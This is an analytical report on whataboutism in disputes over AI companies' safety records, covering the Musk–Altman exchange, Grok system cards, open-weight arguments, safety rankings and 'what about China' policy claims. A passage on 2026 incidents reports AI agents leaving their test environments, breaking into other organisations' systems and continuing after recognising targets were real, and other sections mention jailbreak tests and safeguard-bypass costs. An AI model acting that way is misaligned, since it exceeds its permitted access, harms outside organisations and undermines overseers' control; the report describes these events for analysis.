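# Whataboutism in disputes over AI safety records: how to judge replies that point at someone else

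## What whataboutism is, and five questions for judging it

Whataboutism is the practice of answering a criticism by raising the conduct of the critic or of someone else. The name comes from the words that usually open such a reply, "What about…?" If the conduct is the critic's own, the reply is often a tu quoque (Latin for "you too"), in which the speaker rejects the criticism because the critic does the same thing. Such replies are common in disputes over the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). An AI company's safety record covers its incidents and harms, the tests it ran, the reports it published, and the promises it kept or broke. Some companies answer criticism of their record by naming a rival with a worse one. Governments also do this, usually by pointing at one another.

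People mostly use the word "whataboutism" to dismiss a reply. Lieblich (2024), in *Whataboutism in International Law*, uses it neutrally to describe a reply that points at someone else, and this report does the same. Some of these replies are evasions, but others are correct, and a reader who dismisses them all will miss real double standards.

### Where the word comes from

The practice is older than the name. After Alabama put the Scottsboro Boys, a group of Black teenagers, on trial in 1931, lynching became a stock Soviet answer to American complaints about human rights. Russians eventually made a joke of it, in which an American car salesman asks a Soviet one how many decades an ordinary Soviet man must work to afford a car, and the Soviet salesman answers that Americans lynch Black people. Lynchings did happen and were far worse than any wait for a car, but they have no bearing on how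 long the wait is.

The English word grew out of the Troubles in Northern Ireland. On 30 January 1974, *The Irish Times* printed a letter from Sean O'Conaill about people he called "the Whatabouts". They met every condemnation of the Provisional IRA, the republican paramilitary group, with a list of British wrongs: "What about Bloody Sunday, internment, torture, force feeding, army intimidation?" Three days later, the columnist John Healy turned this into "whataboutery", according to Word Histories' *the coinage of an Irish political term* (2018). McGarry reports in *In a Word . . . Whataboutism* that O'Conaill, a history teacher, was surprised decades later at how far his "whatabout" had spread.

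The earliest known use of "whataboutism" is in a letter from Lionel Bloch to *The Guardian* in May 1978, reprinted in Word Histories' *the emergence of the political term ‘whataboutism’ in 1978* (2018). Bloch complained that nobody could attack the Kremlin without first doing penance for every non-communist dictatorship. But he also argued that the free world must sometimes tolerate the failings of "its less democratic allies". Two days later another reader, T. A. Wright, wrote that Bloch had coined the word "to relieve his mind of unwelcome pressures". Wright had already noticed that people can also use the label to avoid answering a comparison.

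### What a hypocrite's charge is worth

A father who smokes tells his son not to, because smoking is addictive and bad for his health. The son replies that his father smokes. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, uses this case to show that the plain tu quoque fails, because the father's habit does not make the health claim false or the advice bad. If anything, the habit supports the father's case, since a man who thinks smoking is bad for him and still can't stop is evidence that it is addictive.

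The son does have a point, though. If the advice rests on his father's word, the father's conduct is evidence about whether he believes it. Aikin puts three conditions on this. The circumstances have to be similar, so a child with a half-past-seven bedtime has no case against adults who stay up, because adults need less sleep. The lapse has to be a habit, because a vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs may still be sincere. The conduct and the advice also have to be close in time, because an atheist who served as an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind since.

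Even when all of that holds, the damage is to the speaker's authority. Aikin allows that it can also weaken trust in the evidence a little, because a listener who suspects insincerity may suspect cherry-picking too. How much depends on what the listener has to take on trust. A company's own record hardly matters if it publishes a test that a rival's model failed, with enough detail for outsiders to rerun it, but matters a good deal if it offers an anecdote from an unnamed source.

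A critic can lose standing as well as credibility. Standing is the moral right to make a criticism, and it is separate from whether the criticism is true. Lieblich distinguishes standing from credibility. A state that has recently waged a war of aggression may be an unreliable guide to the law on aggression, and it may separately have forfeited the right to condemn others for it. The usual argument that hypocrites lose standing is that they exempt themselves from a rule they hold others to, and so give up the equal footing on which blame rests. But only the hypocrite loses standing, so someone with a clean record can make the same criticism, and the accused then has to deal with it.

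Aikin's paper discusses one more argument from hypocrisy, which often comes up when companies explain why they cannot slow down. If a critic has every means and motive to follow her own advice and still doesn't, perhaps nobody can. Aikin responds with the example of a train robbery. The passengers could overpower the robber together, but one who charges alone will get shot. A passenger who stays seated while urging everyone to rush him is not a hypocrite, because the plan may be good but needs the other passengers to join in.

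### When the comparison is fair

Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, sorts the bad forms of the move, one of which is tu quoque. Another is the red herring, a different topic that a speaker brings in to draw attention away from the original one. Bowell reads the IRA's defenders as using British violence this way, while granting that it was relevant to the Troubles at large. A true and serious matter can still be a diversion, in this case from what the IRA had done. Relative privation means dismissing a problem because a worse one exists. A radio listener may have been doing this when they responded to a proposed ban on some vape flavours with "What about guns?" In a false dilemma, the speaker pretends that only one of two problems can get attention. Bowell's example is the pandemic argument that set the economy against saving lives.

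Her central example is domestic. A father tells Billy to tidy his room before football practice. Billy protests that his brother Bobby's room is just as bad and Bobby has already gone out. Bowell lays the protest out step by step:

1. I have to tidy my room before I go out.
2. Bobby doesn't have to tidy his.
3. His room is as untidy as mine.
4. If both rooms are equally untidy and only I have to tidy up, that's unfair.
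5. If it's unfair, I shouldn't have to do it.
6. So I shouldn't have to tidy my room.

Step 2 may be false, since Bobby may have promised to tidy up when he gets home. If it is true, Billy is right about the unfairness, and his father should explain it. But the argument fails at step 5, because the room is still a mess and it was reasonable to ask Billy to tidy it, whatever Bobby got away with.

Bowell also gives a case in which unfairness does seem to cancel the demand. A manager asks Taylor to work through the weekend but spares Rowan, who has a hockey final. Taylor objects, with some justification. Bowell attributes the difference between this case and Billy's to context, but much of it probably comes from the kind of demand. The weekend's work is a shared task that Rowan could do just as well as Taylor could, so who does it is a question of fairness from the start, whereas Billy's room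 is his own responsibility.

Bowell holds that, in general, whataboutism can be part of a good argument when the neglected case is similar enough to the one under discussion, or at least as serious. In March 2020, the journalist Owen Jones asked why governments did not treat the climate crisis as urgently as the coronavirus. He wanted them to do more about the climate, not less about the virus. A decent rule of thumb for telling the two kinds of comparison apart, though hardly a proof, is to ask whether the speaker wants more scrutiny for the second case or less for the first.

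*Whataboutisms and Inconsistency* (Barceló Aspeitia, 2020) argues that a good "what about" demands that someone justify applying a general principle selectively, and that fairness and hypocrisy are not quite the issue. The demand is legitimate when there are grounds to suspect a hidden bias, which requires more than a hunch but less evidence than belief would. The paper's example comes from the television drama *The Good Wife*. A wedding planner refuses to work for a gay couple because, she says, her religion forbids it. A lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, although Jesus condemned divorce and never mentioned homosexuality. The lawyer wants the real reason for the refusal. If the charge were only inconsistency, the planner could settle the matter by promising to turn away divorced couples from now on, and that would satisfy no one. Nor is the lawyer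 mainly challenging her standing to criticize. A critic can often soften that kind of challenge by confessing first ("I'm the last person who should say this, but…"), but a confession here would not answer the lawyer's question.

That fits replies aimed at the critic, but it fits the Whatabouts badly, since they weren't accusing O'Conaill of anything in particular. In *What About Whataboutism?*, Casey and Aikin (2024) distinguish second-personal replies, in which the speaker charges the critic with inconsistency, from third-personal ones, in which the speaker brings in a party or consideration that the discussion has left out. They treat both as arguments about an argument, because the speaker claims that nobody has weighed everything relevant. Sometimes the speaker is right. For example, a man who carries Tiny Tim out of a burning building has done well, unless he could just as easily have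 also picked up Tiny Tom, who was right beside him.

Someone can always ask another "what about" question. In Casey and Aikin's example, Tamir proposes buying a dishwasher, and Ronda asks about the price, the heat and the installation. These are reasonable questions, but she then asks about the noise, the water, the electricity bill, the residue on the glasses, the breakdowns and the lost pleasure of drying the dishes together. By the end, the proposal looks weak because there are so many questions, even if each is trivial.

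These authors disagree partly about classification, but someone judging an actual reply doesn't need to settle that disagreement. O'Connell (2020), in *Whataboutery*, argues that whataboutism is a red herring to the extent that it is a fallacy at all. Bowell counts the red herring as one of several bad forms. Casey and Aikin accept that second-personal replies resemble the old tu quoque, but want a new category of fallacy for errors about whether a discussion has covered the evidence. Barceló Aspeitia uses "whataboutism" only for the bad cases and gives the good ones another name.

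The disagreement about what the move is for matters more. Barceló Aspeitia asks whether the critic is being honest about her reasons, Bowell and Lieblich ask about fairness, and Casey and Aikin ask about completeness. Each seems right about a different sort of reply, so the first step is to identify which sort it is. Barceló Aspeitia's test is more useful for judging the critic than the accused. For example, a company that criticises a competitor to take its customers has a hidden motive, but its facts may be exactly right.

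### The five questions

The following list is this reference's own synthesis, and none of these authors proposes it as a set. A "comparison case" is the other company, country or event that the reply points to.

1. What was the criticism, and has anyone answered it?
2. What is the comparison supposed to show: that the charge is false, that the critic lacks standing, that someone applies a rule unequally, or that acting alone would fail?
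3. Is the comparison case true?
4. Is it similar, recent and on the same scale?
5. Granting all that, does the conclusion follow?

The questions test whether a reply is sound, not whether it persuades an audience, which researchers have studied with survey experiments.

In an invented dispute, Lab A releases a new AI model without a safety report, the document in which a developer describes the tests it ran and their results. A critic objects, and Lab A replies that Lab B published no report for its latest model either.

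The criticism was that Lab A released a model without a report. Lab A has not produced the report or explained its absence, and by saying "either" it more or less concedes the point. It has offered the comparison in place of an answer. It could have given both by saying that the report will appear on Friday and that people might also ask Lab B for one.

Speakers often leave unclear what they want such a comparison to show, and Lab A does so here. The comparison cannot show that the charge is false, because Lab A's report is still missing even if Lab B hasn't published one either. It could be a challenge to the critic's standing, which has some force if the critic is Lab B's chief executive and none if she is a researcher who has faulted both labs. It could also be a complaint about unequal treatment, in which case the critic's role matters. Lieblich argues that duties of consistency generally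 come with the exercise of public power, and that an accuser's inconsistency matters little in an ordinary private dispute. Lieblich is writing about states, but the idea applies reasonably well here. A regulator that pursues Lab A and ignores Lab B owes an explanation, while a campaigner with limited time can start with whichever lab she likes.

Or Lab A may mean that publishing while its rival keeps quiet would seriously harm it. This is the same argument as in the train robbery, but Lab A has not shown that reporting alone would do such harm. The risk of writing up tests it has already run is not much like the risk of charging a gunman. If the harm is real, Lab A should want a rule that binds both companies, and anyone can check whether it has asked for one.

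The third question is worth asking, even though it sounds obvious, because many comparisons fail at Billy's second step. Lab B may have published its report six weeks late, or inside a longer technical document under another title. If Lab A also names nine other companies, each claim needs its own check, and the length of the list is not evidence for any of them.

Even if Lab B did publish nothing, its case may not be comparable to Lab A's. Lab B's model may have been a small research system with a few hundred users, while Lab A's went to millions of people. Lab B may have released its model before either company had promised to publish reports, or it may have skipped one report in ten years while Lab A skips most of them. These are Aikin's conditions of similarity, closeness in time and habit, applied to companies. The scale also has to match, so a count shouldn't compare Lab A's flagship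 models with every minor update from Lab B.

If Lab A's comparison is accurate, both labs released the same kind of model in the same month and made the same promise, and neither published a report. Lab B then deserves the same criticism. An authority that singled out Lab A has to justify the difference or correct it, because, according to Lieblich, a relevant comparison shifts the burden of argument to the accuser. The comparison also strengthens the case for a rule requiring reports from both labs.

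Lab B's failure to publish a report doesn't show that Lab A did nothing wrong, that its model is safe, or that its own report can wait until Lab B publishes one. Each of these conclusions needs something like Billy's fifth step. Lab A might compare itself to Taylor, whom the manager asked to give up a weekend when Rowan wasn't asked. But Rowan could have done Taylor's work, whereas Lab B cannot report on Lab A's tests. The report is meant to tell outsiders about the risks of Lab A's model, and they learn nothing more about that model from finding out that Lab B's is undocumented too.

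The unfairness may still affect the consequences. Lieblich would weigh how serious it is against how serious the conduct is, and holds that even a valid complaint of bias does not automatically override the original allegation. A regulator that had fined Lab A and knowingly spared Lab B might have good reason to reduce the fine, but it would have no reason to stop asking for the report.

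## When AI companies answer criticism by pointing at each other

On 20 January 2026, Elon Musk shared a post on X that linked ChatGPT to nine deaths and wrote, "Don't let your loved ones use ChatGPT." In five of the deaths, according to DriveSpark's *Sam Altman Raises Questions Over Tesla Autopilot After Elon Musk Blames ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot's interactions "are alleged to have led to death by suicide". Musk runs the carmaker Tesla and the AI company xAI, whose chatbot, Grok, competes with ChatGPT. Hours later Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, posted a reply that was part answer and part whataboutism.

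### ChatGPT, Autopilot and Grok

On the criticism itself, Altman called the deaths "tragic and complicated situations" and said that almost a billion people use ChatGPT, some of whom may be "in very fragile mental states". His main point, which gave TechRadar's *It is genuinely hard; we need to protect vulnerable users* its title, was that OpenAI has to protect those people while keeping the product useful for everyone else. That partly answers the criticism, because Altman accepted that vulnerable people use ChatGPT and that OpenAI has a duty to them. But he didn't say whether ChatGPT had contributed to any of the nine deaths, or what OpenAI would change. Lawsuits may explain his silence, as MEXC counted at least eight wrongful-death suits against the company at the time.

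Altman also accused Musk of inconsistency for complaining sometimes that ChatGPT was too restrictive and sometimes that it was too relaxed. Both complaints can be true, because a chatbot can refuse harmless jokes and still play along with a user's delusions. Someone who objects to both wants the limits in different places. Altman would have had a better case if Musk had once objected to the same safeguards he now found missing, but he gave no example. Even a proven inconsistency would not show whether ChatGPT is safe for a person in crisis.

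Altman then made a counter-charge about Tesla's driver-assistance system, writing, "Apparently more than 50 people have died from crashes related to Autopilot." The Independent's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman clash over ChatGPT murder-suicide* (2026) also quotes his line that he "won't even start on some of the Grok decisions" and his jibe that Musk takes "every accusation is a confession" a long way. TechRadar took the reply to mean that Musk had no standing to accuse anyone. That is the most charitable reading, because crashes in Teslas could hardly show that the charge against ChatGPT was false.

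Altman's Autopilot figure is poorly supported because he named no source. NDTV cites a 2024 report that linked the system to nearly 1,000 crashes and over two dozen deaths, often with drivers who had treated it as fully autonomous. Altman's higher number may include later crashes or use a looser definition. Tesla denies the allegations, though MEXC mentions one Autopilot case in which a jury awarded $329 million. Whatever the exact count, Musk's company evidently has a safety record to answer for.

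Nobody can rank the products by comparing nine deaths with fifty, because both lists count deaths with only an alleged link to the product. Particle.news' *Musk Deposition Alleges ChatGPT Was Tied to Suicides* notes that the claims of severe mental-health harm from ChatGPT remained unproven in court. A crash "related to" Autopilot may have been the driver's fault. Both counts are also incomplete. A death gets onto the ChatGPT list only if a relative, a lawyer or a reporter finds the conversations and makes the connection public.

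The two death counts also need different denominators. Nine deaths among a billion users is about one per 110 million people. That low rate doesn't show that ChatGPT is safe, because many people in a population that size die by suicide every year anyway. The question is whether ChatGPT raised or lowered the risk for its users. Autopilot deaths are most naturally counted per mile driven with the system on and compared with the rate for similar cars on similar roads without it, but Altman gave no mileage. Even with good figures for both, deaths per user and deaths per mile would be different quantities.

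Grok was a much better comparison, but Altman gave it only one short sentence. It is the same kind of product as ChatGPT, and the complaint against it in January 2026 was also about weak guardrails. Users had been generating images of real people, including minors, in bikinis, and X later said it would limit the feature. Musk could hardly criticize a rival's guardrails without first dealing with his own. But that objection didn't apply to the families suing OpenAI, who were making a more serious version of the same criticism.

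Musk's credibility matters less here than his standing, because the nine-deaths claim didn't depend on his word. His credibility does matter where he went beyond the allegations. Writing about a reported murder-suicide the day before, he said ChatGPT "convinced a guy" to do it, as if that were established. He also had a motive to exaggerate, since he was seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft in a lawsuit over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

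That lawsuit produced more comparisons. In a September 2025 deposition, released the following February, Musk said that "nobody has committed suicide because of Grok", as Bizz Buzz's *Musk attacks OpenAI’s safety record in deposition, defends xAI’s Grok* (2026) reports. The absence of known cases is weak evidence that Grok is safer, particularly if fewer people confide in it. At the trial in April 2026, Musk tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the case, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). He testified that people building very advanced AI should not need to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk wanted profit at least as much as OpenAI did,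 without challenging Musk's fears about AI.

Savitt's argument is a tu quoque, but it was more relevant in court than Altman's was on X. Musk claimed that OpenAI had betrayed a charitable mission he had funded, so what he had wanted from it at the time was part of the case. When Altman took the stand in May, Musk's lawyers attacked his honesty and his stakes in companies that OpenAI deals with. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) concluded that any AI leader would find it hard to claim the moral high ground. That may be so, but it is a judgement about the two men and doesn't give ChatGPT's users the information they need about the product.

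### When a competitor's criticism should count

In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as a model's safety report is usually called. Grok had just called itself "MechaHitler" and posted a stream of antisemitic abuse. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called the situation "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks, who does similar work at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, called the missing documentation "reckless".

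Both men worked for competitors. Barak said so at once, adding that this had made him reluctant to post but that "it's not about competition". The disclosure is useful to readers, though it doesn't prove his motive. According to Al-Sibai in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*, Marks granted that OpenAI and Google "have issues" of their own, apparently referring to system cards they had published late. This was more helpful than Barak's disclosure because it answered the obvious "what about OpenAI?" in advance, since publishing a report late is different from not publishing one. It was also an easy concession for an Anthropic employee to make, because both companies are Anthropic's rivals.

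xAI's side answered on the facts. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said it was "false" that xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. That hit a real weakness in Marks's case, because he had gone from the missing document to the claim that xAI did nothing to assess safety before release, which he was in no position to know. But the denial left the original complaint where it was. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quotes Marks wondering which tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Publishing the results would have settled that, and a denial from an adviser could not.

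A competitor's criticism should count in full where outsiders can check it. Anyone could see whether xAI had published a system card. Outsiders could also check Barak's complaint that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons and suicide methods, though this took more effort. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong did so and reported "no meaningful safety guardrails". When a rival's employee relies on inside knowledge or guesses about what happened in private, as Marks did about the testing, the commercial interest is a good reason to wait for someone else to confirm the claim. However, competitors know better than most outsiders what a proper test looks like.

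A critic's employer should meet the standard the critic applies to others, or accept the same criticism when it doesn't. Asked on the stand at the 2026 trial about OpenAI's "safety card", Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?" By then, xAI was issuing what it calls model cards.

### Meta and the risk that closed models carry too

Companies also answer criticism by pointing at the whole industry. In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended releasing the company's Llama models with open weights, so anyone could download the trained parameters and run or alter them. Critics feared that hostile states would use the models. Zuckerberg argued, among other things, that such states are good at espionage and would probably steal closed models anyway.

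This argument points at someone else, but it is relevant. A company that releases a model openly is responsible for the risk this adds compared with keeping the model closed. If a foreign intelligence service would have had an equivalent model anyway, Meta's release gave it little. But the argument applies only to that kind of adversary. A thief who steals a closed model has one copy and some reason to keep it to himself, while a published model also reaches people who could never have stolen one, and Meta can't recall it.

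That November, news outlets reported that Chinese researchers with military links had built a tool on an early version of Llama. Meta replied that its terms prohibited military use, and that one outdated American model mattered little compared with China's own spending on AI. The model's age is relevant to how much risk it added, because the researchers may have had equally good alternatives. By citing China's spending, Meta moved to a larger subject and left the question about Llama unanswered. The ban on military use was a weak defence because anyone could download the model and run it without Meta's help.

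Tests from 2026 show that the claim that closed models are risky too is truer of some closed models than others. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured what an attacker would have to pay to bypass the safeguards of four leading models. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks, while the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open models fared worst in a separate comparison of how models behave as autonomous agents. A company that releases open weights could fairly cite Gemini's result to argue that closing a model doesn't guarantee safety, but citing it to show that others are worse would not address the safety of the company's own model.

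### Common yardsticks

FAR.AI's comparison is more useful than Altman's because FAR.AI asked every model the same question under the same conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic had tried something similar in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Both relaxed some outer safeguards so the tests could run.

Neither company's models did better on every test. OpenAI (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 against four of its own models. The Claude models did best when a user tried to talk them out of the developer's instructions. They were worse than OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, at resisting jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's training. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Techzine's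 *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse.

OpenAI warned that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", and its test on conflicting instructions shows why. Human testers had found the trick conversations by working on particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then replayed them to all the others, so it expected Claude to do well. An automatic grader also made mistakes, and correcting for them brought Claude level with o3 in one of the jailbreak tests. The results come from deliberately difficult scenarios, so neither company could use them to say how often its rival's model does harm in ordinary use. Still, each company let a competitor look for faults in its models and publish them, which is more than Musk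 or Altman offered.

The broadest measure is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, from testing before release to protection for whistleblowers. The experts graded against absolute standards, so a company could not earn a good mark just by being better than the others. The table gives the overall grade, the score out of 4.3, and the grade for current harms, one of the six domains.

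| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Anyone at OpenAI who wants to argue that xAI has a worse safety record can therefore cite this table, which is better evidence than a count of car crashes. But the same table gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+ six months earlier. The ranking also depends on the domain. Meta scores well above the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall but below both on current harms. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

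The index has limits that matter in an argument between companies. It relies mostly on what companies disclose, so a secretive company and a careless one can look alike. Only five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey, and xAI did not. The reviewers chose their own weights, and not all of them graded every domain. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own views, since a company does better if it answers the survey or endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. The institute also says that harms such as wrongful deaths, which Musk and Altman were fighting about, are difficult to attribute or "compare consistently across companies".

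The reviewers also found companies pointing at each other in their own safety policies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger threshold, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors do. That condition relies on the same argument as Aikin's train robbery example, that acting alone would achieve nothing. Companies that believe this should support a joint pause, and Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option, but the institute notes that the proposals leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

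### Statements about the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, first OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI couldn't cite a rival's incident in its first statements, because Anthropic's disclosure came nine days later. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes Altman's admission that "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." As AI executives called for more detail, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) that the company was still investigating. He also called the attack "indicative of the times we are in", according to *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). He seems to be vaguely describing an industry-wide problem, but he doesn't blame anyone else.

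In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic admitted the incidents, said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and commended OpenAI for publishing its report. It then compared its incidents with OpenAI's, calling its own "otherwise quite different". It said it had found them in its own review before the affected organisations noticed anything. It also thought the fault lay more in how the tests were run than in the models' values, and said its newest model had stopped when it recognised that the systems were real.

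This comparison is very different from Lab A's "what about Lab B?", because Anthropic had already answered for its own conduct. The differences also matter to anyone deciding what to fix. But Anthropic chose points of comparison that make it look better. By its own account, it started the review because OpenAI had gone public, and it had missed its earliest incidents, from April, for about three months. An older Claude model had carried on after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations, while OpenAI had disclosed a break-in at one. The programmer Willison (2026) described the incidents as "similar (albeit less impressive)".

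The comparison was provisional because it was based on the handful of incidents known in July, and later news made it less certain. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions online in another test, this time with internet access that the testers had deliberately given it. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents.

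Both companies also paused some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI committed to a two-week halt in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Anthropic stopped some tests and kept its riskier training environments shut for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports. The pauses were short and partial, and neither company stopped developing new models. But they show that a company can halt risky work without waiting for its competitors, which weakens the case for making every pause conditional on competitors pausing too.

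On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, agreed the same day, though all three could have replied by pointing to Anthropic's own incidents. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, warns readers not to overlook the competitive, financial and political interests behind such statements. In his essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, whatever other companies did. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic keeps this promise and whether the three who agreed with Amodei offer the same access.

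## The "what about China" argument in US policy

People often respond to proposed rules for American AI companies by asking "What about China?" The question can introduce either of two arguments, only one of which deserves a long answer.

The weak argument is that Chinese developers behave worse, so American ones need no rules. This is relative privation, and it fails for the same reason as Billy's complaint about his brother's room. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer of Facebook, came close to this argument in 2019, in a reply quoted by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. She answered worries about the power of American tech companies by saying that people worried about Chinese ones too, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up".

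The strong argument is about consequences. A rule slows American companies down, Chinese companies overtake them, and the world ends up worse off than it would have been without the rule. There is no fallacy in reasoning this way, because anyone judging a rule has to consider how other countries will respond to it. The argument needs four premises:

1. The rule would slow American developers materially.
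2. China would not hold back its own developers.
3. The American lead is small enough for the delay to matter.
4. Losing the lead would do more harm than the rule prevents.

All four have to be true of the same rule. A duty to publish test results and a cap on the speed of development differ greatly here, so nobody can judge the claim that "regulation" will let China win the race until the speaker says which regulation.

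### Who makes the argument

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made AI companies liable if someone used their tools to cause "severe harm", for example by releasing a biological weapon. In an open letter, AI entrepreneurs and researchers called the bill "catastrophic" for innovation and said it would let "places like China take the lead in development of this powerful tool". That September, columnist Catherine Thorbecke replied in the Taipei Times that China had been advancing rapidly despite heavy-handed oversight at home.

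President Donald Trump gave a much shorter version of the argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", as Superville and Tang report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He allowed that "we can put guardrails", but said that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen". That last remark is important to his argument because, if the dangers are imaginary, a safety rule prevents nothing and even a tiny delay is a loss.

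Anthropic, which wants regulation, makes the most developed version of the argument. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, it argues that democracies must lead in AI because the political systems that lead can shape the rules and norms for everyone else. Its chief executive, Amodei, used the argument again in November 2026, during the debate over federal AI legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he also proposes a law with compulsory testing, audits and speed limits. Trump, by contrast, used competition with China to play down the need for any check at all.

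### What a rule costs in time

In 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the cost of AI safety rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The main AI safety bills that year required the biggest companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, spend roughly $5 million and $15 million a year, and he allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work. Training a next-generation model would probably cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

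People at AI labs told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested estimating it at 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the outside audits and location-reporting chips he expected to be demanded next. He estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. With costs 2% higher, American companies could train a model about 9.8 times as big as China's best, instead of ten times.

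Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If equal percentage changes in computing power are worth equal amounts of time, a 2% loss sets American developers back three to six days.

However, added expense is a poor measure of lost time. A rich company can pay 1% more without losing a day, whereas a compulsory thirty-day wait before release requires little extra spending but loses the company a month of sales. It is clearer to calculate the delay directly. Suppose a rule slows all AI development in the United States by 1% for 24 months. Developers would lose 0.24 months of work, or about a week. If the rule slowed them by 25%, they would do 18 months of work in 24 months and end up six months behind where they would have been.

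| Slowdown over 24 months | Work lost | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1 week | 4% | 1% |
| 10% | 2.4 months | 40% | 13% |
| 25% | 6 months | 100% | 33% |

These percentages are illustrative, not measurements of any actual bill, and they assume that Chinese developers continue at full speed. They show why the same argument can be silly against one rule and serious against another. At 1%, the United States would lose first place only if its lead were about a week, while at 25% it would lose a six-month lead.

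Alexander's estimate covers only lighter rules. He considered stronger demands mainly to say that most people who want a pause want China to pause too. By November 2026, Amodei was proposing limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Such limits are meant to slow development, so their supporters can hardly say that they cost 1%. Alexander concedes that the Chinese threat would be a relevant reply if regulation ever became strong enough to slow American AI substantially and China had solved its chip shortage by then.

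Some safety rules might even lengthen the US lead over China. Alexander points out that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI is also harder for Chinese spies to enter, and that tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle to China.

### How big the lead is

Alexander's one-to-two-year figure is a 2025 estimate based on computing power, not on comparisons of finished models. Chinese models are often cheaper to use than American ones and "by some measures" just as capable, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the lead is closer to six months than eighteen, a 10% slowdown would use up much of it.

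A country can also lead in AI in more than one way. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that China is already ahead in open-weight models, and that users downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. On this view, the important lead is in supplying the models that the rest of the world builds on, and restrictions on American open models would do damage that would not show up in a comparison of computing power. Alexander thinks China is most likely to win in applications, so he is more concerned about laws that make every school or small business assess its use of AI, such as Colorado's 2024 act, than about tests for the few companies that train giant models.

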